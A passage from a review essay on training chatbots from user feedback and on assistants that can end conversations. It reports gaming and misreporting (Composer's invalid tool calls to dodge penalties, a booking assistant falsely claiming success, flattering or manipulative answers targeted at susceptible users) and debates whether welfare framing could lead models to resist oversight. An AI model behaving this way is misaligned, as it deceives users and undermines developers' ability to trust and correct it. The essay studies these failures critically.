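Judge bias might still explain some of that drop. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so a uniform bias against feedback-based answers would have lowered the MT-Bench scores too, and most of those rose. But if judges make more mistakes on problems that are hard for them, the bias should be stronger on WildBench. Human graders could in principle settle this, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried human comparisons on a small scale and found that the answers were too long and the subjects too varied for people to judge reliably.

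### Training on real conversations

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, made the same comparison as Liu and colleagues but trained the model differently. Using WildChat conversations from 1,268 users, they had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its own answers instead of imitating a stronger model. They then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. The model also received a short summary of each user's tastes, based on their earlier chats. In the control version, the model wrote its new answers without seeing the old answer or the complaint.

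The main test used later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier chats and judged whether that person would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original one. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons, the control version 46.3%, and the version trained with complaints 52.0%. Training without complaints therefore raised the win rate by nearly 14 points, and adding complaints raised it by another 5.7. The complaints helped much less on two general tests that didn't take individual users into account. The version trained with them scored 51.2 on Arena-Hard, against 50.0 for the control, and 35.2% against 34.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correcting for length. The model may have learned more from the feedback about particular people's tastes than about answering well in general.

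Ten people also compared answers, 50 each, and preferred the model trained with complaints to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. That supports the claim that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the complaints helped, because the participants didn't compare that model with the control version.

Jin and colleagues used reward models to filter out poor examples, including rewrites that scored below the original answer. The version trained with complaints gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with this filter, but only 2.5 without it. They also replaced ChatGPT's old answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on another company's output, but kept the users' messages. The complaints were therefore about different answers from the ones in the training data, which could have made the complaints less useful.

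A separate experiment used maths problems, where scoring depends less on an LLM judge's preferences because answers are right or wrong. Simulated users pointed to the faulty step in 10,000 wrong solutions, and the model learned from its own rewrites. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. There was no control group that rewrote the solutions without feedback, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback. Human annotators had also located the errors by checking the solutions step by step, which few users would do.

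Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the hindsight method on four small models. Most of their training data came from *WildFeedback*, a selection of WildChat conversations with signs of dissatisfaction, corrections or requests for revision. They left out conversations with no reply from the user, which left 14,000 conversations and about 50,000 replies. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B and for a second run on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

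| Test | Before training | Feedback-rich chats | Random chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and the main results have no margins of error, so an increase of a point or less could be noise. But a program can check the answers on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, so a judge's preference for polished writing can't explain the improvement on those two tests. Training on the feedback-rich chats also produced better scores than training on the random ones on every test, as we would expect if the users' replies carried the useful information.

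Results for the other models were mixed. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts, and two versions of Olmo3-7B gained between 0.9 and 1.4 on AlpacaEval. Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged answers instead cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, which isn't surprising, since older models wrote those answers and users were often unhappy with them.

None of these main comparisons includes KTO or rewriting, so they don't show which of the three methods is best. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) hints at what kind of feedback suits the hindsight method. Kara and Ersoy trained a model on criticism from another model instead of from users. Criticism that followed the solution step by step beat reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points, and beat showing the correct solution by 5.27 points.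 A complaint like "It leaves out 31 March" has some of this precision, because it identifies the part of the answer that failed.

The hindsight method cannot distinguish a fair correction from a harmful request. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers, and that the method would need further safeguards.

### A small model that learns every night

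These studies used models trained on a fixed collection of old chats. A deployed model that keeps learning would answer each day using what it learned the night before, so its mistakes could build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs, lasting from six days to a year.

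Most runs took place in a simulated online shop, where the 0.6-billion-parameter model had to find and buy a suitable product. It began with a score of about 13 out of 100. When it trained on attempts that had actually succeeded, it reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When it judged its own work instead, it averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Letting it read the user's comments while judging itself didn't prevent the decline. In the year-long runs, that version peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

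Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge, which read the user's reaction and did not change during the run. Some simulated shoppers thanked the assistant for trying but left without buying anything, and the judge counted these conversations as successes. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, when the assistant had learned from one to three of these failed conversations.

An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks, but their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. The judge had accepted few failures in these runs, but it had also accepted only about two lessons a day. Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell.

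A second benchmark simulated customer service, where customers can't see whether the assistant has changed their booking. They often thanked the assistant for work it hadn't done, and 80% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures. When the larger model learned from the accepted attempts, its success rate fell from 23% to 4%. The rate also fell, to 13%, when the model learned only from true successes, perhaps because most of those came from one type of task. Each kind of training was run only three times, so the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

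The spreadsheet has the same problem. A user with no invoices on 31 March may sincerely thank the model, and a judge could interpret that thanks correctly but still teach the model to leave out the last day.

Kongsilp's company funded the work, and all the users were simulated, so the collapse rates are weak evidence about real products. The task was also unusually narrow. In the shop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase, which it did on 19% of test tasks at the start and 99% after two weeks with the best judge. Skills like that may be easier to gain and lose than the ability to write a correct formula. Still, a single bad lesson can matter when there are few others. In seven of the 20 shop runs that used the separate judge, the model learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those runs ended at 3 or below.

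### Where the two sides agree, and a test for the rest

Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues both found that models could use a specific complaint when given one. On the LMSYS data, a reward model that was also given the complaint scored GPT-4o-mini's answer higher than the original 89% of the time if GPT-4o-mini had used the complaint, and 81% if it hadn't. Both studies also found that automatic scorers often rate the answer written without feedback higher. Both treat raw complaints as noisy, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded about half of theirs because they wouldn't apply to other users.

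There is disagreement about whether the scorers are right. It's also unclear whether a correction that helps in one chat improves the model for the next person.

A training experiment could test both. Researchers would collect real complaints about tasks that a program can check, such as formulas and short pieces of code, and train three copies of the same model, each on a different set of rewritten answers. The first set would be rewritten using the user's complaint, the second without a complaint, and the third using a complaint from an unrelated chat. The third set would show whether any effect came from the content of the complaint or just from giving the rewriter an extra instruction. The rewriter, the filter and the number of examples would be the same for all three.

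The trained models would then answer new requests, and a program and an LLM judge would each score the answers. If the model trained on real complaints got more formulas right but scored lower with the LLM judge, that would support Don-Yehiya and colleagues. If it scored lower with both, that would suggest the drop on WildBench reflected a real decline in answer quality.

For tasks without a checkable answer, the people who made the new requests could choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote them. About 800 choices would give a good chance of telling a true preference of 55% from an even split. The users who originally complained could make the same choice for their own old requests. If they preferred the model trained on complaints and new users didn't, the feedback would be better suited to personalising answers than to changing the model for everyone.

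## Training on ratings and engagement: live systems and simulations

Companies that train on live traffic often use simpler signals than a written correction, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a Tab press that accepts a suggestion. These signals are easy to count, but a model can learn to get more of them without giving better answers. OpenAI released a model with this problem in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

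OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was the extra reward signal based on thumbs ratings. In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

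The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model, had generally looked good. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to check for it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

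Users soon published examples. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists several, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user said that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger. Published excerpts can leave out earlier instructions that led to such answers, but OpenAI itself said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

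By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced by early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully be finished for paying users later that day.

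Ratings therefore helped cause the fault, and the A/B tests, which also count ratings, helped it get through the release process. Complaints then helped expose it. Users rate one answer at a time, and a single flattering answer can be pleasant. In a public complaint, a user can quote the answer and explain the danger, and people who never received such an answer can read the complaint and object.

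It's less clear how much the ratings were to blame. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second account said that each of the combined changes may have contributed, but called this an early assessment. OpenAI could have measured the effect of the ratings by training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models, but neither account reports such an experiment.

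OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, OpenAI also said it would revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

### How a larger weight changes the winning answer

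OpenAI hasn't published its scores or weights, but an invented example shows how an added reward can have this effect. Suppose the invoice user asks whether the spreadsheet is ready to send to an accountant. An accurate answer points out that the total leaves out 31 March. A flattering one praises the layout and says the sheet is ready. Training scores each answer with

R = R_primary + w × R_thumbs

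where R_primary is the main reward, R_thumbs is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and w is the weight on ratings.

| | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R_primary | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| R_thumbs | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| R when w = 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| R when w = 0.7 | 1.01 | 1.09 |

The accurate answer leads by 0.20 on the primary reward and trails by 0.40 on thumbs, so the flattering answer wins when w is above 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5. The flattering answer can also win at a fixed w if the primary reward gets weaker. For example, if w is 0.3 and the primary scores are halved, the accurate answer gets 0.49 and the flattering one gets 0.51.

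Small differences in R can have large effects on what the model writes. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a common form of that penalty, fully optimised training gives

odds of flattering over accurate = starting odds × exp((R(flattering) − R(accurate)) / c)

where c is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and c is 0.05, it ends up flattering the user 17% of the time when w is 0.3 and 83% of the time when w is 0.7.

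The two rewards agree on many requests. A correct March formula will probably score higher than a faulty one on both, so a larger w makes the correct formula more likely. The harm is limited to requests where people prefer the worse answer. A test suite with few such requests could show no decline, which may be why OpenAI's offline tests looked good.

### What OpenAI has said since

In its August 2025 post *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI says it has "changed how we use feedback" and is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term. It doesn't explain in the post what it changed or whether thumbs data still contributes to the reward.

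*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, December 2025) reported on Altman's "code red" call to improve ChatGPT. Passages from it that ziyunli quotes on a personal website describe a method OpenAI staff called LUPO, or "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

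If that report is right, OpenAI was training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. The newspaper's sources were people involved in training, and OpenAI's posts don't mention LUPO.

According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman's memo also asked for "better use of user signals". Tangermann takes this as a decision to raise engagement even if sycophancy increases, but "better use" could also include correcting for the bias that OpenAI had found in April.

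VentureBeat reported that Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, warned that models tuned for praise lose the ability to disagree with users. He said the problem extended beyond OpenAI to others such as Microsoft's Copilot.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta has published much more detailed results from training on a user reaction. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, giving their predictor of heart reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Unlike in the invoice example, each reward model had its own set of requests. For each request, the model wrote four answers, and training used the one with the highest reward. Meta then compared the three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million messages for each.

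| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on refusal test | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means only 28 more per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for the larger gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every message were independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

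The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the last. Those percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. If the published scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means that the original version's answer would win about 56% of comparisons under the helpfulness model. That is a noticeable loss, but much smaller than "16%" might suggest.

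The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also found that the heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. They relied on the safety reward to correct for those penalties, but unsafe answers still rose slightly.

The version with the largest weight also began to say goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a chat. The model learned to produce the farewell without the good conversation that usually comes before it. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its developer didn't intend.

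The farewells can explain only a small part of the 28% gain. If a message with "bye" gets twice as many hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. The rest probably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to judge than the farewells because some users may be better off with a friendlier assistant.

Han and colleagues also propose using the predictor to screen models before release. Across ten earlier models, none of them trained directly on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in Meta's A/B tests. For the two models that Meta did train directly on hearts, the predictor's average score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The intervals are too wide to be sure the gap is real, but we would expect a gap in this direction if the models had learned to exploit the predictor's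 mistakes.

### Accepted code at Cursor

Cursor's Tab model suggests edits while a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept one. The company can use that choice as the reward directly, without first training a model to predict it. A simplified version appears in Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

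0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor says its real reward is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

The company reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative to the old model, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error, and a programmer can accept code that later turns out to be wrong.

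Developers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an outside re-creation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. If a programmer spent 12 seconds checking a suggestion before accepting it, the model would be trained as if they had rejected it.

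Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, learned two ways to avoid penalties in training, according to Jackson and colleagues. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples earned no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

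Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than training in a simulation, because real users want to get things done and won't put up with them. They write that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want. The GPT-4o update shows that a model can get worse when the reward doesn't capture this. Many programmers will notice when an assistant stops editing their files, but a person who gets flattering advice may be pleased with it for a long time.

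### Rewards for continued chatting

Some developers have rewarded their models for keeping users in conversation. Irvine and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a system on the Chai app, where people talk to chatbots for entertainment. They trained a reward model on signals such as whether the user continued the conversation. The chatbot wrote several possible replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

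Training a model to prolong conversations can make its replies worse. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained models on several signals from BlenderBot chats. Optimising for conversation length could produce more controversial or unfriendly replies than the original model gave, while optimising for positive sentiment could reduce them. On practical tasks, rewarding length can also favour less helpful replies, because a user who needs six messages to get a working March formula has a longer chat than one who gets it at once.

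Training on Meta's hearts had almost the opposite effect. The model said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Both signals are supposed to show that users are happy, but hearts reward the model for ending a chat, while the other signal rewards it for prolonging one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (2023) proposes training on retention itself, using characters in a text-based game as its example. The developer gives two versions to similar groups of players, tests statistically which group does better on a business measure, and treats that group's version as the preferred one in training. Because the comparison is randomised, it avoids some of the bias in voluntary ratings. But each result reflects everything a version said to its whole group, so it doesn't identify which replies made people stay.

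Han and colleagues had similar doubts about retention. They found it much harder to predict than hearts, because it's a long-term outcome only weakly connected to any particular answer. On Meta's chatbot, users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds. These are correlations between users, and the published A/B results cover hearts but not retention, so neither shows whether training on hearts brought more people back.

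OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return each day, week or month, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But someone who has become emotionally reliant on the assistant may also come back every day, and would count as a success by this measure.

### Simulated users who rewarded harmful answers

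A model can also learn which users are easiest to please with a bad answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users, because an experiment on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used four kinds of conversation:

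- Users with problems such as gambling or drinking talked to a therapy chatbot, and liked it when the chatbot encouraged them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed, and they couldn't see the error.
- Users asked whether to try something risky, and had a good experience if they did it.
- Users asked political questions and liked agreement.

A second language model played the user and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. In every round, the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. The chatbot was trained on these with KTO, the method for single labelled answers, and then held new conversations.

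Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medicine taken from work. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the effect wasn't limited to one small model.

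In those tests every user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users, in which as few as 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and gave the others appropriate advice. In one example, the same model answered one user harmfully and another well, although their stories were almost identical and only their listed character traits differed.

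A small group can have a large influence partly because training used only the highest- and lowest-rated examples. If all users' examples were ranked together and the susceptible 2% of users gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to 32% of the positive examples (2% divided by one sixteenth).

The model also needs to recognise whom it's talking to. Suppose, with invented ratings, that a susceptible user gives harmful encouragement 0.9 and honest advice 0.5, while another user gives them 0.1 and 0.7. If q is the probability that a user is susceptible, encouragement earns more on average when

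0.4q > 0.6(1 − q)

which means when q is above 60%. If only 2% of users are susceptible, a clue in the chat would have to be about 74 times as common among them as among other users to push q that high.

In the main experiment the clue was very strong, because the profiles of susceptible users described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues also tried weaker clues. When they removed the profiles and made the two groups hard to tell apart, the model struggled to distinguish them after one user message but had no trouble after two. In another version both groups began with identical information, so the model could learn about a user only from the later conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others, so imperfect targeting can harm ordinary users too.

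These experiments show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but they can't show how often it would happen in a real product, because the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and used language models to play the users. In a study with real people, which Williams and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of the problem, in which models learned to mislead paid raters about whether answers were correct.

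The GPT-4o update came five months after the study by Williams and colleagues, and some of the answers users reported resemble those of the simulated therapist. OpenAI said that memory, which gives the model information about the user, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's accounts don't compare vulnerable users with others, so they don't show whether the model had learned to target anyone.

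### Asking later, measuring longer and testing separately

A delayed rating can help when users find out later that an answer was wrong. If the accountant discovers the missing invoices within a week, the chance of a thumbs-up might be 0.60 for the accurate answer and 0.20 for the flattering one. The accurate answer would then win at any positive w. But many users won't respond a week later, and some never discover that they were flattered. For example, a person whose poem the model overpraised may never learn what it would have said honestly.

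Cursor's measure of whether its model's code is kept is the closest thing to live evidence for training on a delayed signal. In an A/B test, the improved version of Composer raised that measure by 2.28%. Cursor didn't compare training on this signal with training on immediate reactions, so the test doesn't show that the delay helped. The delay is also currently short, since Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

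Training on longer-term satisfaction would reduce the reward for answers that please people only briefly. It could also make manipulation worse, because a model rewarded over months can get more reward by changing what its user wants or making the user dependent on it. Williams and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that predicts this. Their attempts to train with conversations of up to 10 steps didn't produce much more harm than training with shorter ones, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence against the prediction. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of models trained on short-term and long-term satisfaction.

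Sycophancy tests don't depend on users' ratings, and they should catch a broad change like the one in GPT-4o. They're much less likely to catch a model that misbehaves with only a few people. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and many scored about the same as before training. The therapy chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored no differently from the original. A better test would compare the model's answers to pairs of users who differ only in how easily they seem to be influenced.

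Changing the training data helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the data, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful even as its scores on the public tests improved. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but the booking assistant switched from lying about bookings to the less obvious tactic of talking users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

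Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also gets a high helpfulness score. In the invoice example, a minimum primary score of 0.7 would exclude the flattering answer however large w became. They haven't tested this. It would depend on the helpfulness model giving flattery low scores, and a reward model trained on people's preferences may score flattery highly too.

OpenAI's promise to let testers block a release is based on one case, in which testers noticed something that the ratings didn't show. The company hasn't said how often testers have similar doubts about models that turn out to be fine. Without that number, it's hard to know how many good updates the new rule would delay for each bad one it stopped.

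## Assistants that can end a conversation: what has been built and observed

Most chats end when the user stops writing, but a few assistants can end one themselves. Microsoft's Bing chatbot did this in 2023. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) attributes this to an automated classifier and to the chatbot's system prompt. One version of that prompt, which a user posted online and described as approximate, instructed the chatbot to end the conversation in any "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". In February 2023 Microsoft also limited chats, at first to five turns, because long sessions could confuse the model.

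Users complained that Bing closed chats too often. Ensign and colleagues think Microsoft used closures mainly to avoid controversial answers. That would explain the complaints, since Microsoft presumably preferred closing some chats needlessly to risking embarrassing press coverage.

In Auren/Seren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, the model can block a user from all chats, either for a period it sets or permanently. According to a post about the app's testing, the model imposed long blocks only after abuse or serious rule violations.

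### How Claude closes a chat

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end conversations in its consumer chat apps. The model does this with a tool, a command it can issue during a chat. Suppose a user keeps insulting Claude or repeating a harmful request:

1. Claude refuses, or objects to the abuse, and tries to steer the conversation towards something productive. It is supposed to try this several times.
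2. If the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else, Claude has to leave the chat open. The tool's instructions, as Ensign and colleagues summarise them, go further and rule out closing a chat in any potential case of self-harm, violence or mental health crisis.
3. Claude warns the user explicitly, another requirement in the tool's instructions.
4. If the user carries on, Claude can call the tool. The user can then send no more messages in that chat and sees the notice "Chat ended by Claude".

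A user can also ask Claude to end a chat. Claude then explains that the closure is permanent and asks the user to confirm.

The exception for people at risk can conflict with the feature's purpose. Someone who describes a plan to attack a former partner and keeps insulting Claude for refusing to help is being abusive, but may also be about to hurt somebody. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should keep talking, presumably because it can't direct the person to support once the chat is closed.

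The closure affects only that chat. The user can start a new one immediately, or edit and retry an earlier message in the closed chat, which creates a new branch. Anthropic kept this option so that people wouldn't lose important long conversations. An abusive user can also use it to go back to the message before the ending and try something else, so the feature can interrupt abuse but can't do much to prevent it.

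The user can also rate Claude's message or press "Give feedback", and Anthropic asks people to do so if Claude ending a conversation surprises them. The storage terms for rated chats also apply to this feedback.

### The rule against cruelty to models

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced a new version of the company's rules, which now prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule took effect on 12 November, as Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* confirms. By then Claude could also end abusive conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

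According to the announcement, as quoted by Hindustan Times, the rule is for extreme cases in which users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose". The rule doesn't cover common kinds of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research. Anthropic says Claude's ability to end these conversations will remain its "primary enforcement mechanism". The company can also warn users, limit their access or close their accounts, as it can for any breach of its policy, but it hasn't said when it would do so for cruelty to a model.

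Anthropic's rule against tormenting the assistant also applies inside other companies' products, but the announcement mentions ending conversations only on Claude.ai and in Claude Code. If a user torments the assistant in a company's accounting software, for example, that company may have to build its own way of closing the chat.

Anthropic has not published a full definition of abuse, as Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) points out. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the company didn't immediately answer a question about what would count.

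A definition would help because hostility towards chatbots is common. Tom's Guide reports that the marketing firm Searchable analysed a year of chats and found that 33% of users swore at or insulted a chatbot at least once. The most frequent triggers were failures to follow instructions (19% of derogatory messages), wrong answers (18%) and misunderstood requests (15%). Nearly all of this hostility should fall under the exclusion for frustration, so the invoice user who swears after a fourth wrong total for March shouldn't lose the chat. Nautilus' *Be Nice to Your Chatbot* (2026) cites a researcher's estimate that 10% to 50% of interactions with conversational agents are abusive. Anthropic must have a much narrower definition of abuse in mind if it expects endings to be rare.

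The hardest cases will depend on the user's purpose, which Claude has to infer from the text. A researcher testing how a model reacts to insults may send the same messages as a person who enjoys insulting it. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) describes a project called an "AI torture chamber", which used research on "pain" in language models to make them produce desperate pleas. Many people who saw the project called it cruelty, though its maker could call it an experiment. Anthropic didn't mention the project in its announcement.

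### The welfare argument and its critics

Anthropic built the feature mainly as part of its work on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude does. It argues that letting the model leave a conversation is worthwhile if the conversation might be bad for the model and leaving has almost no downside for users.

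Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4's preferences before releasing it. The model strongly preferred not to engage with harmful tasks, showed what the company calls apparent distress with real users seeking harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could. This mostly happened when users persisted after several refusals. The results suggest a consistent pattern of behaviour but are weak evidence that the model feels anything. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained this way might well end such conversations whether or not it had any experiences.

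Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, disputes the claim that there is little downside. In a September 2026 essay, he wrote that Anthropic is in effect "training Claude that it may be conscious". CBS News quotes his warning that a very capable system may be impossible to control if it believes it has rights and is entitled to our welfare. He also argues that encouraging people to see chatbots as conscious could lead to delusions and dependence, according to Nautilus. The neuroscientist Anil Seth worries that if text about the new rule ends up in Claude's training data, Claude may learn to act as though it has moral standing and resist human oversight.

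Researchers could test Seth's worry by training two copies of a model, one with documents about the rule and one without, and comparing how they respond to correction or shutdown. The danger also seems to depend on the reasons a company gives for the feature, since Microsoft let Bing close chats without claiming that Bing had interests to protect. A developer could describe the same tool as a way to stop unproductive conversations.

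Some arguments for the rule don't require Claude to have experiences. Seth himself thinks that abusing chatbots would be bad for the people who do it, an argument that goes back to Immanuel Kant. Cameron Berg, who runs the research institute Reciprocal, calls such abuse a bad social habit and says that being nice to chatbots takes very little effort. Adnan Masood, an AI architect at the technology company UST, is more concerned about future models learning from hostile chats. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* mentions a Reddit theory that Anthropic wants politer training data, but found no hard evidence for it.

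Engadget also quotes the journalist Kat Tenbarge, who sees the rule as proof that technology companies will moderate violence against AI before violence against women and minorities. The section of Anthropic's policy that contains the new clause also prohibits harassing people and creating intimate images of them without consent. Her criticism is stronger when applied to enforcement, because Claude can end an abusive chat immediately, while people harassed with AI-generated material usually have to report it and wait.

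There is also a safety argument for letting assistants end conversations. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. In one set-up, the model tried to solve impossible puzzles and was told "Still wrong" every time. In another, a second model dismissed its work and kept changing the requirements over seven turns. Gemma's replies showed more frustration than in matched control conversations, and after seven rejections it was substantially more likely to break rules. Berg's own study, published in September, induced a "pain" state in open models, and some of them deleted users' files or photos.

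If deployed models react like this, leaving a conversation early could prevent some harm. But the invoice user also rejects answers repeatedly when the formula is wrong four times in a row, and Anthropic's policy excludes that kind of pushback as a reason to end a conversation. To act on this argument, Anthropic would have to let Claude leave people with ordinary complaints, who most need an answer. Training models to stay steady after criticism looks more promising. In the Gemma study, fine-tuning reduced frustration, although none of the interventions tested worked perfectly.

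### How often models leave when they can

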